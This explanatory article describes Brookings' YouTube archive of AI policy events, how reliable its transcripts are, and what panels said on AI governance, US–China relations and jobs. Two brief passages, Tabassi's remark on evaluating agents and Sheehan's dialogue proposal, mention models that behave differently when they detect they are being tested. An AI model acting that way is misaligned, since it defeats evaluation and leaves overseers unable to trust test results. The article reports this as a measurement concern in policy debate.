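# The Brookings Institution's YouTube channel and its recorded events on AI policy

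## What is on the channel, and how does an event get there?

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit public policy think tank in Washington, D.C. The philanthropist Robert S. Brookings founded it in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research. It spent about $105 million in 2025 and describes its research as nonpartisan. Besides books, reports and commentary, it produces public events, mostly panel discussions, speeches and interviews with officials. Brookings webcasts most of these events live and then keeps the full recordings on YouTube. Its channel had about 161,000 subscribers in December 2025, according to *Top YouTube Channels of Think Tanks*, a ranking by the vendor tubics. The channel has covered many subjects besides AI, including Brexit, Pakistani politics and bank regulation.

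The Brookings Institution has five research programs: Governance Studies, Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, and Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regions. Its *About Us* page, which is old and undated, lists the number of experts as more than 300.

Brookings has no single program for AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET), directed by Elham Tabassi, works across the whole institution and organized both of the 2026 events described below. The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI), directed by Nicol Turner Lee, is part of Governance Studies. The two overlap a good deal. At a November 2023 event on AI safety, an AIET fellow moderated a panel that included a CTI fellow, and the interim head of Governance Studies gave the welcome (transcript in Brookings Institution, 2023).

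Two other Brookings units also cover AI. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy project, runs events through its own website. The Brookings Institution's *AI + work*, the registration page for the project's online panel with the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, sent viewers to that site rather than the main Brookings one. The John L. Thornton China Center, part of Foreign Policy, approaches AI through diplomacy. Its director, Ryan Hass, recorded the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode on US–China dialogue, on the sidelines of a United Nations conference on AI. Foreign Policy has also convened a recurring dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), published in China Daily, covers the January 10, 2025 session on AI and security, which was held at Brookings.

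### From announcement to recording

The April 15, 2026 event "Closing the data gap for AI policy" shows the usual path. It was about the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of AI. The Brookings Institution published an event page with a summary, an agenda and the speakers' names, and invited viewers to watch online and e-mail questions. A separate registration page, *Closing the data gap for AI policy* (2026), gave the time, 3:00 to 4:20 p.m., and linked back to the event page for the webcast. Brookings requires in-person attendees to register in advance but only recommends it for virtual events, according to its 2024 *Terms and Conditions of Attendance*.

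The Brookings Institution labels this event "Online Only" on a topic page that lists past events, but there was an audience in the room. The transcript, the Brookings Institution's *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), gives the location as Falk Auditorium, at Brookings' headquarters, and begins with AIET's associate director, Derek Belle, asking people to take their seats. He told them that staff would bring a microphone to anyone who raised a hand and that there would be refreshments afterwards. The label probably described how the general public could attend, and the people in the hall had invitations. This is a guess, although the terms of attendance do mention invitation-only events.

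On March 11, 2026, Brookings held a conversation with Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, followed by a panel. The public could attend in person or watch online, according to a copy of the announcement in *AI, workers, and national security in a changing world*, a listing by the engineers' association IEEE. Tabassi had 40 minutes with the senator, and the panel had 50. One panelist, the law professor Ashley Deeks, joined by video.

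After the event, the Brookings Institution (2026) reworded the event page. "Join" became "held a discussion", and "can submit" questions became "submitted". The new wording is largely the announcement in the past tense, although it looks like a report of what took place. The phrase "to explore" Kelly's views describes the plan for the discussion, so anyone who wants to know which views he gave has to go to the transcript or the recording.

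Everyone who registers for or attends an event agrees, under the terms, that Brookings may record and livestream it and share it publicly. Press camera crews can take sound from an audio box in the room. According to the terms, "all post-event recordings are available on YouTube with auto-generated captions." That covers every recording but not necessarily every event, since Brookings livestreams "most" in-person events and holds some in private. The transcript follows as a PDF, and the event page stays up for years. The page for a June 2018 forum on AI, the Brookings Institution's *The dawn of a new era* (2018), is still online with its date and room, under the label "Past Event".

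### How YouTube became the archive

By March 2008, Brookings was distributing video as a content partner of FORA.tv, a website for recorded talks and debates, according to a notice from the Carnegie Endowment (2008), another Washington think tank. No source found gives the date Brookings opened its YouTube channel or the total number of videos on it. The channel was in use by December 12, 2012, the date of a copy of its front page in the University of North Texas library's web archive.

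The channel was rather different in that copy, with videos grouped into playlists, usually one for each event. Brookings seems to have posted most events in several pieces. The description for a speech by Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, linked outside the playlist to the "full event video". The channel also carried a filmed podcast, called "@ Brookings", and short discussions in which two or more scholars talked about the week's news, such as the fighting in Gaza or the change of leadership in China.

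In 2015 Brookings captured hundreds of videos of events and conversations. That year it also split off some of its non-event material by launching the Brookings Creative Lab, which had its own YouTube channel, for what *The top Brookings videos of 2015* called "video and visual storytelling". *The top Brookings videos of 2016* included both Creative Lab videos and event recordings. At least six of the ten videos came from panel events, on subjects like blockchain and the British vote to leave the European Union. Others were made for the camera. In one, a researcher used crayons to explain why more schooling does not always bring more learning, and another followed a family trying medical marijuana for a daughter's epilepsy.

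By 2018 the two channels had plainer names. The Brookings Institution's *The top Brookings videos of 2018* invited readers to subscribe to "Brookings Events" and "Brookings Creative Lab". The list had the same mixture, now with a documentary short and a film shot along the border with Mexico. None of its eleven videos was about AI, although Brookings had held a three-hour forum on the subject that June. In December, Brookings was still inviting people to subscribe to the Creative Lab, under its video *Brookings 2018, a year in review* (2018). It is not clear what became of the Creative Lab as a separate channel, and the 2024 terms of attendance refer simply to YouTube.

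Until February 2022, the Brookings Institution also ran a podcast feed of event audio. The podcast directory Lystn lists 205 episodes. The feed stayed active until the end, and its last entries in another directory, Podchaser, are for events on February 14, 15 and 16, 2022. In the closing notice, Brookings gave February 18 as the closing date and told listeners that event audio, video and transcripts would remain on its website and YouTube channel. Brookings gave no reason for the closure in the notice.

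The same year's annual report, the Brookings Institution's *Quality. Independence. Impact* (2022), counted 197 public events and reported that Brookings "now webcasts nearly every public event", with views during the events up 225 percent. The 2018 forum also went out live, with a Twitter hashtag for comments, but by 2022 webcasting had become standard for public events. This makes the archive much more useful to someone who was not in Washington on the day.

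### Quoting from the transcripts

People who want to know what a speaker argued usually start with the transcript, because searching text is quicker than watching ninety minutes of video. The transcript's reliability depends on when Brookings published it.

Brookings used Anderson Court Reporting, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia, to transcribe the 2018 forum. The transcript, the Brookings Institution's *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018), is 103 pages long. On the last page, a notary public certifies that it is "a true record of the proceedings".

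The transcript is good but has errors. NIST, the federal standards agency, appears as "MIST", and the law professor Ryan Calo as "Ryan Kaylo". More seriously, a long passage is attributed to James Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, even though the speaker describes what "we're doing" at Brookings and asks "Jim and Susan" to comment first, Jim being Baker himself. The speaker is almost certainly the moderator, John Allen, who was then president of Brookings, so anyone quoting the passage as printed would attribute it to the wrong man.

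The list of participants at the front is also unreliable. It includes Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security, who was called away that morning, but not his deputy, Scott Tousley, who spoke instead. Baker is missing too.

The transcripts of the two 2026 events carry no certificate. Each begins with a notice that it is an "automated transcript that has been minimally reviewed", a request to check it against the recording, and an address for reporting significant errors. Errors are easy to find. The April transcript at one point calls the computer scientist Ray Perrault "Ray Pinot" and changes his employer, SRI International, to "SRA International", though the title page has both names right. It also has Tabassi describing the "extreme pressure" of having the people who produced the report in the room, where she surely said "pleasure". The March transcript, the Brookings Institution's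 *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), has "Nassau astronaut" for "NASA astronaut" in a reference to Senator Kelly, and gives March 11 as a Thursday instead of a Wednesday.

Slips like these do little harm because a reader can see what the word ought to be, but mistakes in numbers are harder to correct. In April, the AI Index's lead author, Sha Sajadieh, compared AI use in the United States with that in other countries, and the transcript gives the US rank as "28th or 24th" and its adoption rate as 28 percent. She may have misspoken and corrected herself, or the software may have transcribed her incorrectly. The text doesn't show which, so a writer who needs the rank can check the recording or, better, the Index.

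The automated text seems reasonably accurate for ordinary sentences. A reporter for MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Kelly on his plan for AI legislation: "The idea is to make this worker centric; we have to focus on people". The transcript has the same words, apart from an opening "But" and the punctuation. This is weak evidence, since it is only one quotation and comes from a passage with no names or figures.

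A 2026 transcript is therefore best used to find a passage in the video and then play it. The YouTube captions are a poor substitute for listening, because software generates those too and may well get the same names wrong. The video helps with a fault like the one in the 2018 transcript, since a viewer can usually see who is talking. The event page is the better source for job titles and the spelling of names.

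### Finding the AI recordings

The easiest way to find a recording is through the Brookings website, where topic pages on AI list past events with their dates. Visitors can filter the entries by program, topic, region, date and language. The lists also include written work, and one shows a paper from May 2026 directly above the April and March events. Each event page gives the event's exact title, which is the best search term to use on YouTube. Searching there for both "AI" and "artificial intelligence" helps, because older titles tend to spell out the term.

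This method can miss events. The Hamilton Project's events have to be looked up separately on its own site, and an event organized by the Foreign Policy program may be listed under China rather than technology. No complete list or count of the channel's AI videos turned up, so the events discussed here are a selection.

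## What have the events on AI regulation and governance covered?

In 2018 the moderator of a Brookings panel asked whether it was too early for rules on AI. By 2026 no speaker disputed that some rules were needed, and much of the discussion was about how little anyone could measure. Three events show the change: a forum on June 12, 2018, a discussion on April 26, 2023, and the AI Index event on April 15, 2026. At a fourth event, in March 2026, Senator Mark Kelly tried out a proposal six months before he introduced a bill. This account is based on the transcripts of all four events.

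### 2018: too early for rules?

The 2018 forum had three panels, on security, company uses and law. Darrell West, then head of Governance Studies, opened it by asking how to get the benefits of AI "without incurring the downside".

Nicol Turner Lee, then a fellow at CTI, put the "too early" question to the law panel. All three speakers said no, for different reasons. John Delaney, a Democratic congressman from Maryland who had founded the House AI Caucus, thought government had neglected basic updates. He had to disclose who paid for his campaign ads on television and radio but not online, and he believed Russia had used social media in the last election because of that gap. Julia Powles, a research fellow at New York University, pointed out that laws on discrimination and liability already applied to AI. Nicolas Miailhe, president of the Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted an international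 panel to settle the facts about AI, modeled on the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had taken effect less than three weeks earlier. Miailhe, who is French, called it a bet made from "extreme industrial weakness", because the big American companies could afford to comply and small European firms might not be able to. Powles liked its limits on hoarding data and on reusing it for new purposes, but thought it left individuals with too much to do to protect themselves.

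Turner Lee suggested starting with biased systems, such as facial recognition and the algorithms that courts use in bail and sentencing. Powles replied that fixing the bias could make matters worse, because a facial recognition system that now misses some groups would then recognize everyone, resulting in "ubiquitous surveillance". She wanted to ask first whether anyone should use the system at all. That question hardly comes up in the 2023 and April 2026 discussions.

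On the security panel, Susan Hennessey, a Brookings fellow and former National Security Agency lawyer, argued for waiting. She said legislatures are bad at predicting technology, so Congress should educate itself for now and let judges deal with particular cases. Her view was nearly the opposite of Delaney's, but they sat on different panels and never debated it. James Baker, the former FBI general counsel, worried more about the government's own AI purchases. In the Brookings transcript, he says that an agency has to be able to explain its AI in court, and that adversaries who don't care how their systems work may move faster.

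The moderator summarized Google's new principles, released that week, as ruling out work on AI for weapons and surveillance. Baker thought publishing them was good for public debate. Hennessey called the refusal reasonable but said the drawback was that other companies would build the systems and Google would have no say in how.

### 2023: advice for the president

Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023) is the transcript of an event held five months after the release of ChatGPT. The event was about the National AI Advisory Committee, 26 people the government had appointed to advise the president. The committee had released a draft of its first report that day. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings fellow who moderated the event with Jessica Brandt of AIET, said he had never seen so many online questions for a Brookings program.

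Four members spoke, each in a personal capacity. Miriam Vogel ran EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI. Susan Gonzales founded AIandYou, which teaches marginalized communities about AI. Reggie Townsend headed data ethics at the software company SAS, and Swami Sivasubramanian was a vice president at Amazon Web Services.

The speakers agreed on a good deal. Vogel recommended the risk management framework that NIST had published in January, a voluntary guide to identifying whom an AI system might harm. Townsend thought most of the harms were familiar, so lawmakers should see how existing law applied before writing many new laws. He also wanted the public to have the kind of basic safety knowledge about AI that it has about electricity, such as not sticking a fork in a socket.

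A data science student in the audience replied that the fork rule enforces itself, and asked how anyone would enforce rules on AI. Vogel said the draft called for properly funding and staffing the agencies responsible, and that the committee had agreed on little beyond that. In reply to another question, Townsend said the report did not settle who is responsible when a model produces disinformation. Another questioner asked about repealing Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. The committee had mostly produced guidance, and Vogel explained that it advised the president and had not taken up legislation.

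Gonzales, the bluntest speaker, said that some chief executives had announced their commitment to responsible AI a week after gutting their ethics teams, and that one company's statement was full of phrases like "aspire to" and "strive to".

In 2018 Amir Khosrowshahi, an Intel executive, had disputed the idea that AI was a black box, but Sivasubramanian now doubted that even the people who built large language models could explain why one gave a particular answer. He concluded that high-stakes uses need human judgment, and gave the example of a radiologist checking a scan.

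### April 2026: the missing data

In its announcement of the AI Index event, Brookings (2026) complained about "lagging and incomplete data sources and inconsistent disclosure practices". Sajadieh, the Index's lead author, discussed these gaps as well as the findings, and her theme was that AI is spreading faster than the institutions around it can adapt. By her figures, 88 percent of organizations use AI in at least one part of their business. More than 80 percent of students use it for schoolwork, but fewer than half of schools have a policy on it. Many studies of clinical AI do not use real patient data.

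For regulation, the most serious gap is in what companies disclose. More than 80 percent of the notable models that industry released came without their training code, Sajadieh said, and for several of the largest, developers no longer report the size of the model or of its training data. Models also outgrow the tests meant to rank them, sometimes within months. Regulators therefore know less about each generation of systems while the systems get stronger. (A partial remedy, the voluntary HAIP Reporting Framework, had its own Brookings event in January 2026.)

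#### Workforce data

David Wessel, who directs Brookings' Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy, then had about 20 minutes to ask what is known about AI and work. His guests were Ray Perrault, co-chair of the Index's steering committee, and Sharat Raghavan, who leads economic research at LinkedIn.

Perrault most wanted a consistent count of the people in each country who can develop AI. He thinks this matters more than investment, which mostly reflects how many people are working on the problem. Spending is also hard to compare between countries. A US research grant goes largely to graduate students and perhaps a professor's summer salary, whereas European professors draw salaries for all twelve months, so the same sum pays for different things. There is very little data for China, although the number of papers gives a rough idea of the size of its research community.

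Raghavan had LinkedIn data on which skills members list and which ones employers ask for, and job postings that mention AI skills had risen 70 percent, but none of this shows whether a worker with AI gets more done. He called even the effect on hiring "a little bit hazy". In a January report, LinkedIn had found that hiring followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI, with some weakness in particular jobs such as copywriting. Perrault was more confident that recent graduates were finding it harder to get work. He was less sure why, because companies that blame AI for layoffs may have overhired in the pandemic or may prefer to spend the money on data centers.

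Perrault's best example of the problem was a study that had found, about a year earlier, that experienced programmers became less productive with AI tools. He said the researchers wanted to repeat it but could not find enough programmers willing to work without the tools. The Brookings transcript names the group responsible as "Meta", but he almost certainly meant METR, a research nonprofit that published such a study in 2025. If he is right about the reason, some of the missing data will remain unavailable, because measuring a tool's effect requires a comparison group that does not use it.

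An economist in the audience asked whether there was yet a framework that gives consistent answers on both productivity and jobs. Raghavan said there wasn't, because many current frameworks test AI on one-step tasks, and most jobs don't consist of such tasks.

#### Measuring the systems themselves

Sanjay Patnaik, who directs Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets, moderated the last panel. Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and the Index's other co-chair, said that safety engineers in aviation and medical devices have a whole set of methods for understanding a complex system and keeping it out of dangerous states, and that AI has nothing comparable.

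Tabassi, AIET's director, said that evaluation is getting harder because of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. An evaluator can test a chatbot by asking a question, scoring the answer and running the test again. With an agent, the evaluator has to judge a long series of decisions, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently because the agent's actions change its surroundings. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the source may be impossible to find by the time something visibly fails. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In her view, a better benchmark would not fix this because the whole method of evaluation no longer suits the systems being tested.

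This was the most useful part of the event, but it ended without much of a plan. Patnaik asked who should set the standards for reliable information. Gil called for more investment in the science of measurement but didn't say who should set the standards. Russell Wald, executive director of the Stanford institute that publishes the Index, wanted a stronger role for universities because they have less of a financial stake than the AI companies. Nobody on the panel proposed requiring companies to publish what they now withhold, though that seems the obvious thing to discuss.

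Wald did give a good warning that policy debates become dated quickly. He said people spent an enormous amount of time in 2023 and 2024 on compute thresholds, which limit rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but were barely talking about them in 2026. He overstated this a little, since the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on advanced models both use such thresholds.

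The sharpest disagreement was between the panel and the audience. Sajadieh had reported that only about 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries compared. Gil and Wald attributed much of the public's fear to misinformation and to news outlets seeking clicks, though Gil also blamed computer scientists for explaining their field badly. A man in the audience then asked about people who are well informed about something, such as a data center planned for their community. Gil replied that people resent AI companies but would not cut back their own use. Patnaik said residents should consider the alternatives, such as a chemical factory. Neither reply addressed the possibility that the residents understood the project and objected to it.

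### Senator Kelly's fund

Kelly had given an example of this in his conversation with Tabassi, a month before the AI Index event. A data center company had approached an Arizona community late in the process, wanting 250 megawatts of power and as much water as 50,000 homes use. The city council voted the proposal down. Elsewhere in the state, companies that built a relationship with the community early, in places with enough power and water, got approval. On this account, local opposition depends a good deal on what a company asks for and when.

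His main proposal was an AI Horizon Fund. AI developers, data center operators and other companies that benefit from AI would pay into it, and the money would help train workers and expand the electricity grid. He said that two utilities in greater Phoenix supply about eight gigawatts each, and that companies hoping to arrive within five years want about eight more from each. Utilities normally pass the cost of expansion on to all their customers, including retired people who already switch off their air conditioning to save money.

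Josh Rudolph of the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, asked whether only the developers of the most advanced models would pay, or also the companies that deploy them. He also asked whether small startups would be exempt and how foreign firms would be treated. According to the Brookings Institution transcript, Senator Mark Kelly had no answers yet and said he was still talking to the companies. At the event, he cited estimates of "12 million unemployed people" by 2030 or a couple of years later. His press release for the plan he was describing, *Kelly Releases AI for America* (2025), instead refers to "12 million job transitions", which would include people who move straight into other work. In September he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would set up a federal trust fund for workers and communities, according to his announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make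 Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Tabassi also asked about Anthropic, an AI company that had objected to the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, after which the Pentagon cut ties with it. The dispute raised the same question as the Google case in 2018, but this time a contract was at stake. Kelly sided with the company and said Congress should act through the next annual defense bill. He wanted a human involved wherever possible, but accepted exceptions when speed was necessary. He recalled that in the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft fired missiles before the Iraqi radars they were meant to hit had been switched on, and the missiles' electronics then guided them to their targets.

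### How much do speakers say about catastrophic risk?

These four events covered little about the long-term dangers of AI. In 2018 Delaney complained of "Doomsayers" such as Elon Musk, who he said "have no ability to predict" the end of the world, and added that innovation has generally been good for humanity. His point about prediction is fair, but it also counts against confident optimism. Miailhe politely disagreed. He said preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "an act of conviction, not an act of science", but the speed of progress made it worth doing. He thought work on present problems such as biased algorithms would lay the foundation.

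The risk of human extinction from AI does not seem to have come up at the April 2023 panel, although an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models had been in the news for a month. The panel discussed jobs, discrimination, false answers and deepfakes. In April 2026 Wald mentioned extinction only as one of two extremes in the American press, where AI is either "fairy dust" or "it's gonna kill all of us". Tabassi noted that models can behave differently under test, a problem central to the worry about losing control of AI, but she raised it as a measurement problem and the discussion moved on.

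Brookings has addressed catastrophic risk outside these four events, in a November 2023 event on AI safety and a full episode of its TechTank podcast in September 2026. In that episode, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, West talks with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and the Brookings scholar Bill Galston about current proposals on AI safety. Still, someone who watched only the four governance events would come away thinking that other people exaggerate catastrophic risk, and would have heard little of the argument for taking it seriously.

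### Who gets invited?

Twenty-four people spoke at the four events, not counting hosts and moderators. Eight came from universities and outside research organizations, six from companies, four from Brookings and three from nonprofits. The other three were a Homeland Security official and two elected Democrats.

No trade unionist was among the speakers. Patnaik opened his April 2026 panel by observing that technologists, economists and labor representatives expect very different things from AI, but his panelists were two academics from the AI Index and a Brookings colleague. Unions do have views on the subject. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements of his bill from the heads of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. The speakers also included no one who spoke as a resident near a data center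 or as a person harmed by an automated decision. Speakers mentioned such people, as when Gonzales quoted a Baltimore teacher, or they spoke from the audience. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no speakers either, though their products and policies came up repeatedly.

Some of the companies whose executives spoke at these events also fund Brookings. In 2018, West disclosed support from Intel and Microsoft, which both had executives on his panel. Kerry disclosed Amazon's support when he introduced Sivasubramanian in 2023, adding that Brookings is committed to its independence and that the speakers' and moderators' views were their own. Brookings lists Amazon as a donor of $500,000 to $999,999 for a later period, July 2024 to June 2025.

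Nothing in the transcripts suggests that anyone was invited because of a donation. Sivasubramanian was there as a member of a government committee, and his remark that nobody can fully explain a language model did not promote Amazon's products. He did, however, cite a figure for how much faster Amazon's coding assistant makes programmers, and in 2018 Microsoft's Carolyn Nguyen described her company's app for blind users and its $50 million environmental grant program. No one on stage questioned either of them about these claims.

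## What do speakers argue about US–China competition and about jobs?

The governance events dealt mostly with rules inside the United States. Speakers at the events on China first discussed countries that want to depend less on American technology, and later discussed what the US and Chinese governments could usefully tell each other when an AI system goes wrong.

### Sovereign AI

On October 21, 2025, Brookings held a full-day conference about American AI abroad. The White House had released its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's goal was American dominance in AI, and it included a program to export "full-stack" packages. The stack is the layers AI depends on, such as energy, computing power, data and skilled people. But many likely customers want "sovereign AI", which Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, defined as industrial policy in which governments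 put the development, use and control of AI in the hands of domestic actors.

*The American AI Stack and the World*, Brookings' recap of the conference, reports that Chavez has counted more than 100 sovereign AI projects since ChatGPT came out. He compared the result to a "Jenga stack" in which each country supplies some of the blocks and gets the rest from partners, rather than building everything itself. Marc-Étienne Ouimette, a member of Canada's AI task force, also called complete control an unreasonable goal. He wanted Canada to find the layers where it has something to bargain with, including energy, critical minerals and open-source designs. He said smaller countries would have a better chance if developers found methods that don't depend on ever more computing power.

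Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, was concerned more broadly with sovereignty, which he defined as Europe's ability to decide its own future. AI was only one part of it. He said Europe used to worry about the Chinese company Huawei and now worries about American cloud providers. *American AI in a Changing World* (2025), Broadband Breakfast's trade news report on the panel, gives his estimate that Europe buys about 80 percent of its digital technology from outside. He objected to "conditionality", or political conditions attached to technology deals. Ouimette treated dependence as something to manage, whereas Timmers thought the supplier's behavior was a large part of the problem.

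Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Yale Law School, pointed out that the American and Chinese governments had published AI plans within three days of each other. She thought Beijing had scored a "rhetoric win" by presenting itself as an inclusive partner while Washington talked about dominance. She said developing countries do not want to be pawns in the rivalry. She also said both governments are debating "managed interdependence", or how far to stay connected to a rival's supply chains while keeping control of what matters.

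The moderator, Joshua Meltzer of Brookings, said that private investment in AI in the United States was more than $100 billion in 2024, 12 times the amount in China, which helps explain American confidence. He still concluded that American policy would need trusted, reciprocal partnerships to succeed. In the two published accounts, nobody on the panel makes the administration's case, which might be that most countries will buy the best product whatever they think of the seller. The discussion would have been better with a speaker willing to argue that.

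A later panel at the conference covered open models, which a country can run on its own machines. David Cox of IBM and Frank Nagle of the Linux Foundation said many supposedly open models keep their code and training data closed. They also said businesses are turning to smaller open models to save money and avoid being tied to one vendor.

### Talking to Beijing

At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The next high-level exchange on AI was due by November, ChinaTechNews reported in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). By mid-November, neither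 government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Brookings scheduled an online event about the dialogue and the channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for November 23. No recording, transcript or list of speakers was found.

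An earlier online discussion, on October 6, is the best substitute. Brookings announced it as *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026), and the fullest account is China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making cooperation look promising, though its reporter also included some discouraging remarks.

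Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China center, proposed "selective sharing". The US and Chinese governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and put off negotiating what each side must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested that technical experts from both countries share what they know about testing whether people could lose control of a system, and about models that behave differently when they detect a test. Each country could then make its own models safer without promising to restrain itself or trusting the other to do so.

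James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more skeptical. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, he replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the two countries see the risks differently and that nobody has the data such negotiations would need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Neither Chan nor Sheehan was asking for a treaty, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

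For the November talks, Sheehan wanted a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible and said official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Brookings' unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua has lasted through bad periods because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", in the words of Brookings' summary of its July podcast.

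The weakness of Chan's plan is that information both sides already have won't help much in an emergency. The plan's value would have to come from officials getting used to talking to each other.

### The view from Congress

The distrust was plain in February 2025, when Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, spoke at Brookings. They led the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. AI was a small part of the conversation, and much of the rest was about TikTok, trade and Taiwan (Brookings transcript, *How Will Congress Approach US-China Relations?*, 2025).

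Moolenaar was mainly concerned about American investment in China. He acknowledged "tremendous benefits to mankind" from AI, but said American money had paid for Chinese technology with both civilian and military uses, which China could use against American troops. He wanted clear rules on which investments abroad are acceptable. He also worried about data, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to hand over what the government asks for. He mentioned new AI services whose data is accessible in China, probably meaning the chatbot DeepSeek, which had become popular the month before.

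Krishnamoorthi agreed that investment rules should be written into law and said the country could not "keep bouncing from one executive order to another". A bill had nearly passed that December. He was fairly flexible about Chinese investment in the United States. He said licensing Chinese technology could help American companies catch up and then overtake, just as Chinese companies had done with American technology. Moolenaar responded with a security concern from his district, where a Chinese battery company wanted to build within 100 miles of a military camp.

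In March 2026, Senator Kelly warned that other states will try to steal American AI, according to the Brookings Institution transcript. He therefore wants the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting it. He also expected adversaries to let machines make decisions to kill that the United States would leave to people, and thought this could give those adversaries an advantage in battle.

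### Can the United States slow down?

Kelly's second worry is a version of a general problem. If one country slows AI development to make it safer, a rival that doesn't may get ahead, and each can use the other as a reason to keep going. *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a September episode of Brookings' podcast "The Current", covers this problem. Thomas Wright, a Brookings foreign policy scholar, talked with Chan and Elham Tabassi about runaway AI, regulation and the technology race. Brookings' description of the episode also includes the question of whether fear of extinction is drawing attention away from more immediate threats, but doesn't give either guest's answer.

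The episode is a podcast, not an event recording. Brookings lists a YouTube playlist as one place to listen, but podcasters often post audio without video there, and nothing found shows that anyone filmed the conversation.

The race argument depends on how close the race is. Meltzer's investment figure suggests a comfortable American lead. The China Daily report, however, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A small gap makes it look riskier for one country to slow down alone, but it also gives Washington more reason to talk to Beijing, since a dangerous model could come from either country. Chan had also questioned the premise of a race in June on another podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, about how the two countries'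 AI strategies differ.

### Steering AI: the 2024 debate

The economists who have spoken about jobs care less about speed. David Autor wanted to change the direction of AI development. "We are not advocating for slowing things down," he said in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for 'Pro Worker-AI' Plan In New Paper* (2026).

His MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu had made the same case in a Brookings webinar on April 25, 2024. In the transcript, *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said companies can use AI to take over workers' tasks, to give workers better information, or to create new tasks and products, as the internet did. AI's effect on jobs therefore depends on people's choices. He thought they were choosing badly, partly because developers were obsessed with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as making models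 humanlike, and partly because large companies wanted to cut labor costs.

Russell Wald of Stanford was more optimistic, because early studies showed AI mostly assisting workers. In one experiment, people with an AI tool did better than people without it, and those warned that the tool was unreliable did best, because they were more careful. The experiment doesn't show whether employers will keep as many staff when their staff get more done.

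Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, expected plenty of work in the near future but thought many people would be unable to take it. They might have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place, or prefer unemployment to a job that doesn't fit their idea of themselves. He thought that later in the century there might not be enough demand for human work. The state would then have to share out much of the income that people now get through wages. It would also have to decide whether to give people money or jobs, which he said depends largely on whether one thinks work gives life meaning.

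Susskind wanted to steer AI too, but he doubted that anyone could. One reason was that it is hard to know in advance whether a tool will help workers or replace them. Engineers might design a system to help doctors judge whether a freckle is cancerous, and it might become so good that the doctor just gets in the way. His other reason was political. Governments have known for decades how to encourage cleaner energy, but many people think they have done too little.

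Acemoglu replied that some cases are easy. Automated teaching is bad for teachers and probably for students, while a tool that shows a teacher what each student finds difficult is good for both, yet the second kind gets hardly any money. He also thought the climate example supported him, because although some of the money was wasted, without those investments the world would face three degrees of warming instead of still debating 1.5. "We'll make mistakes, but I'll welcome those mistakes," he said. His reply answers the political doubt well, but it doesn't really address the freckle example, in which the designers meant well and the technology later changed.

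### What makes AI "pro-worker"?

On February 25, 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and their colleague Simon Johnson presented a much more developed version at the Hamilton Project's online event. Their accompanying essay, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

The definition is based on the idea that expertise pays well when a valuable task requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but a guard needs at most three days of training and earns about $40,000 a year, while a controller needs years and earns about $145,000. A technology that lets anyone do the controller's job would lower the controller's pay, even if it made each controller more productive. The essay sorts technologies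 into five types on this basis.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experienced workers may lose | Unclear |
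| New task-creating | Fiber optics, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

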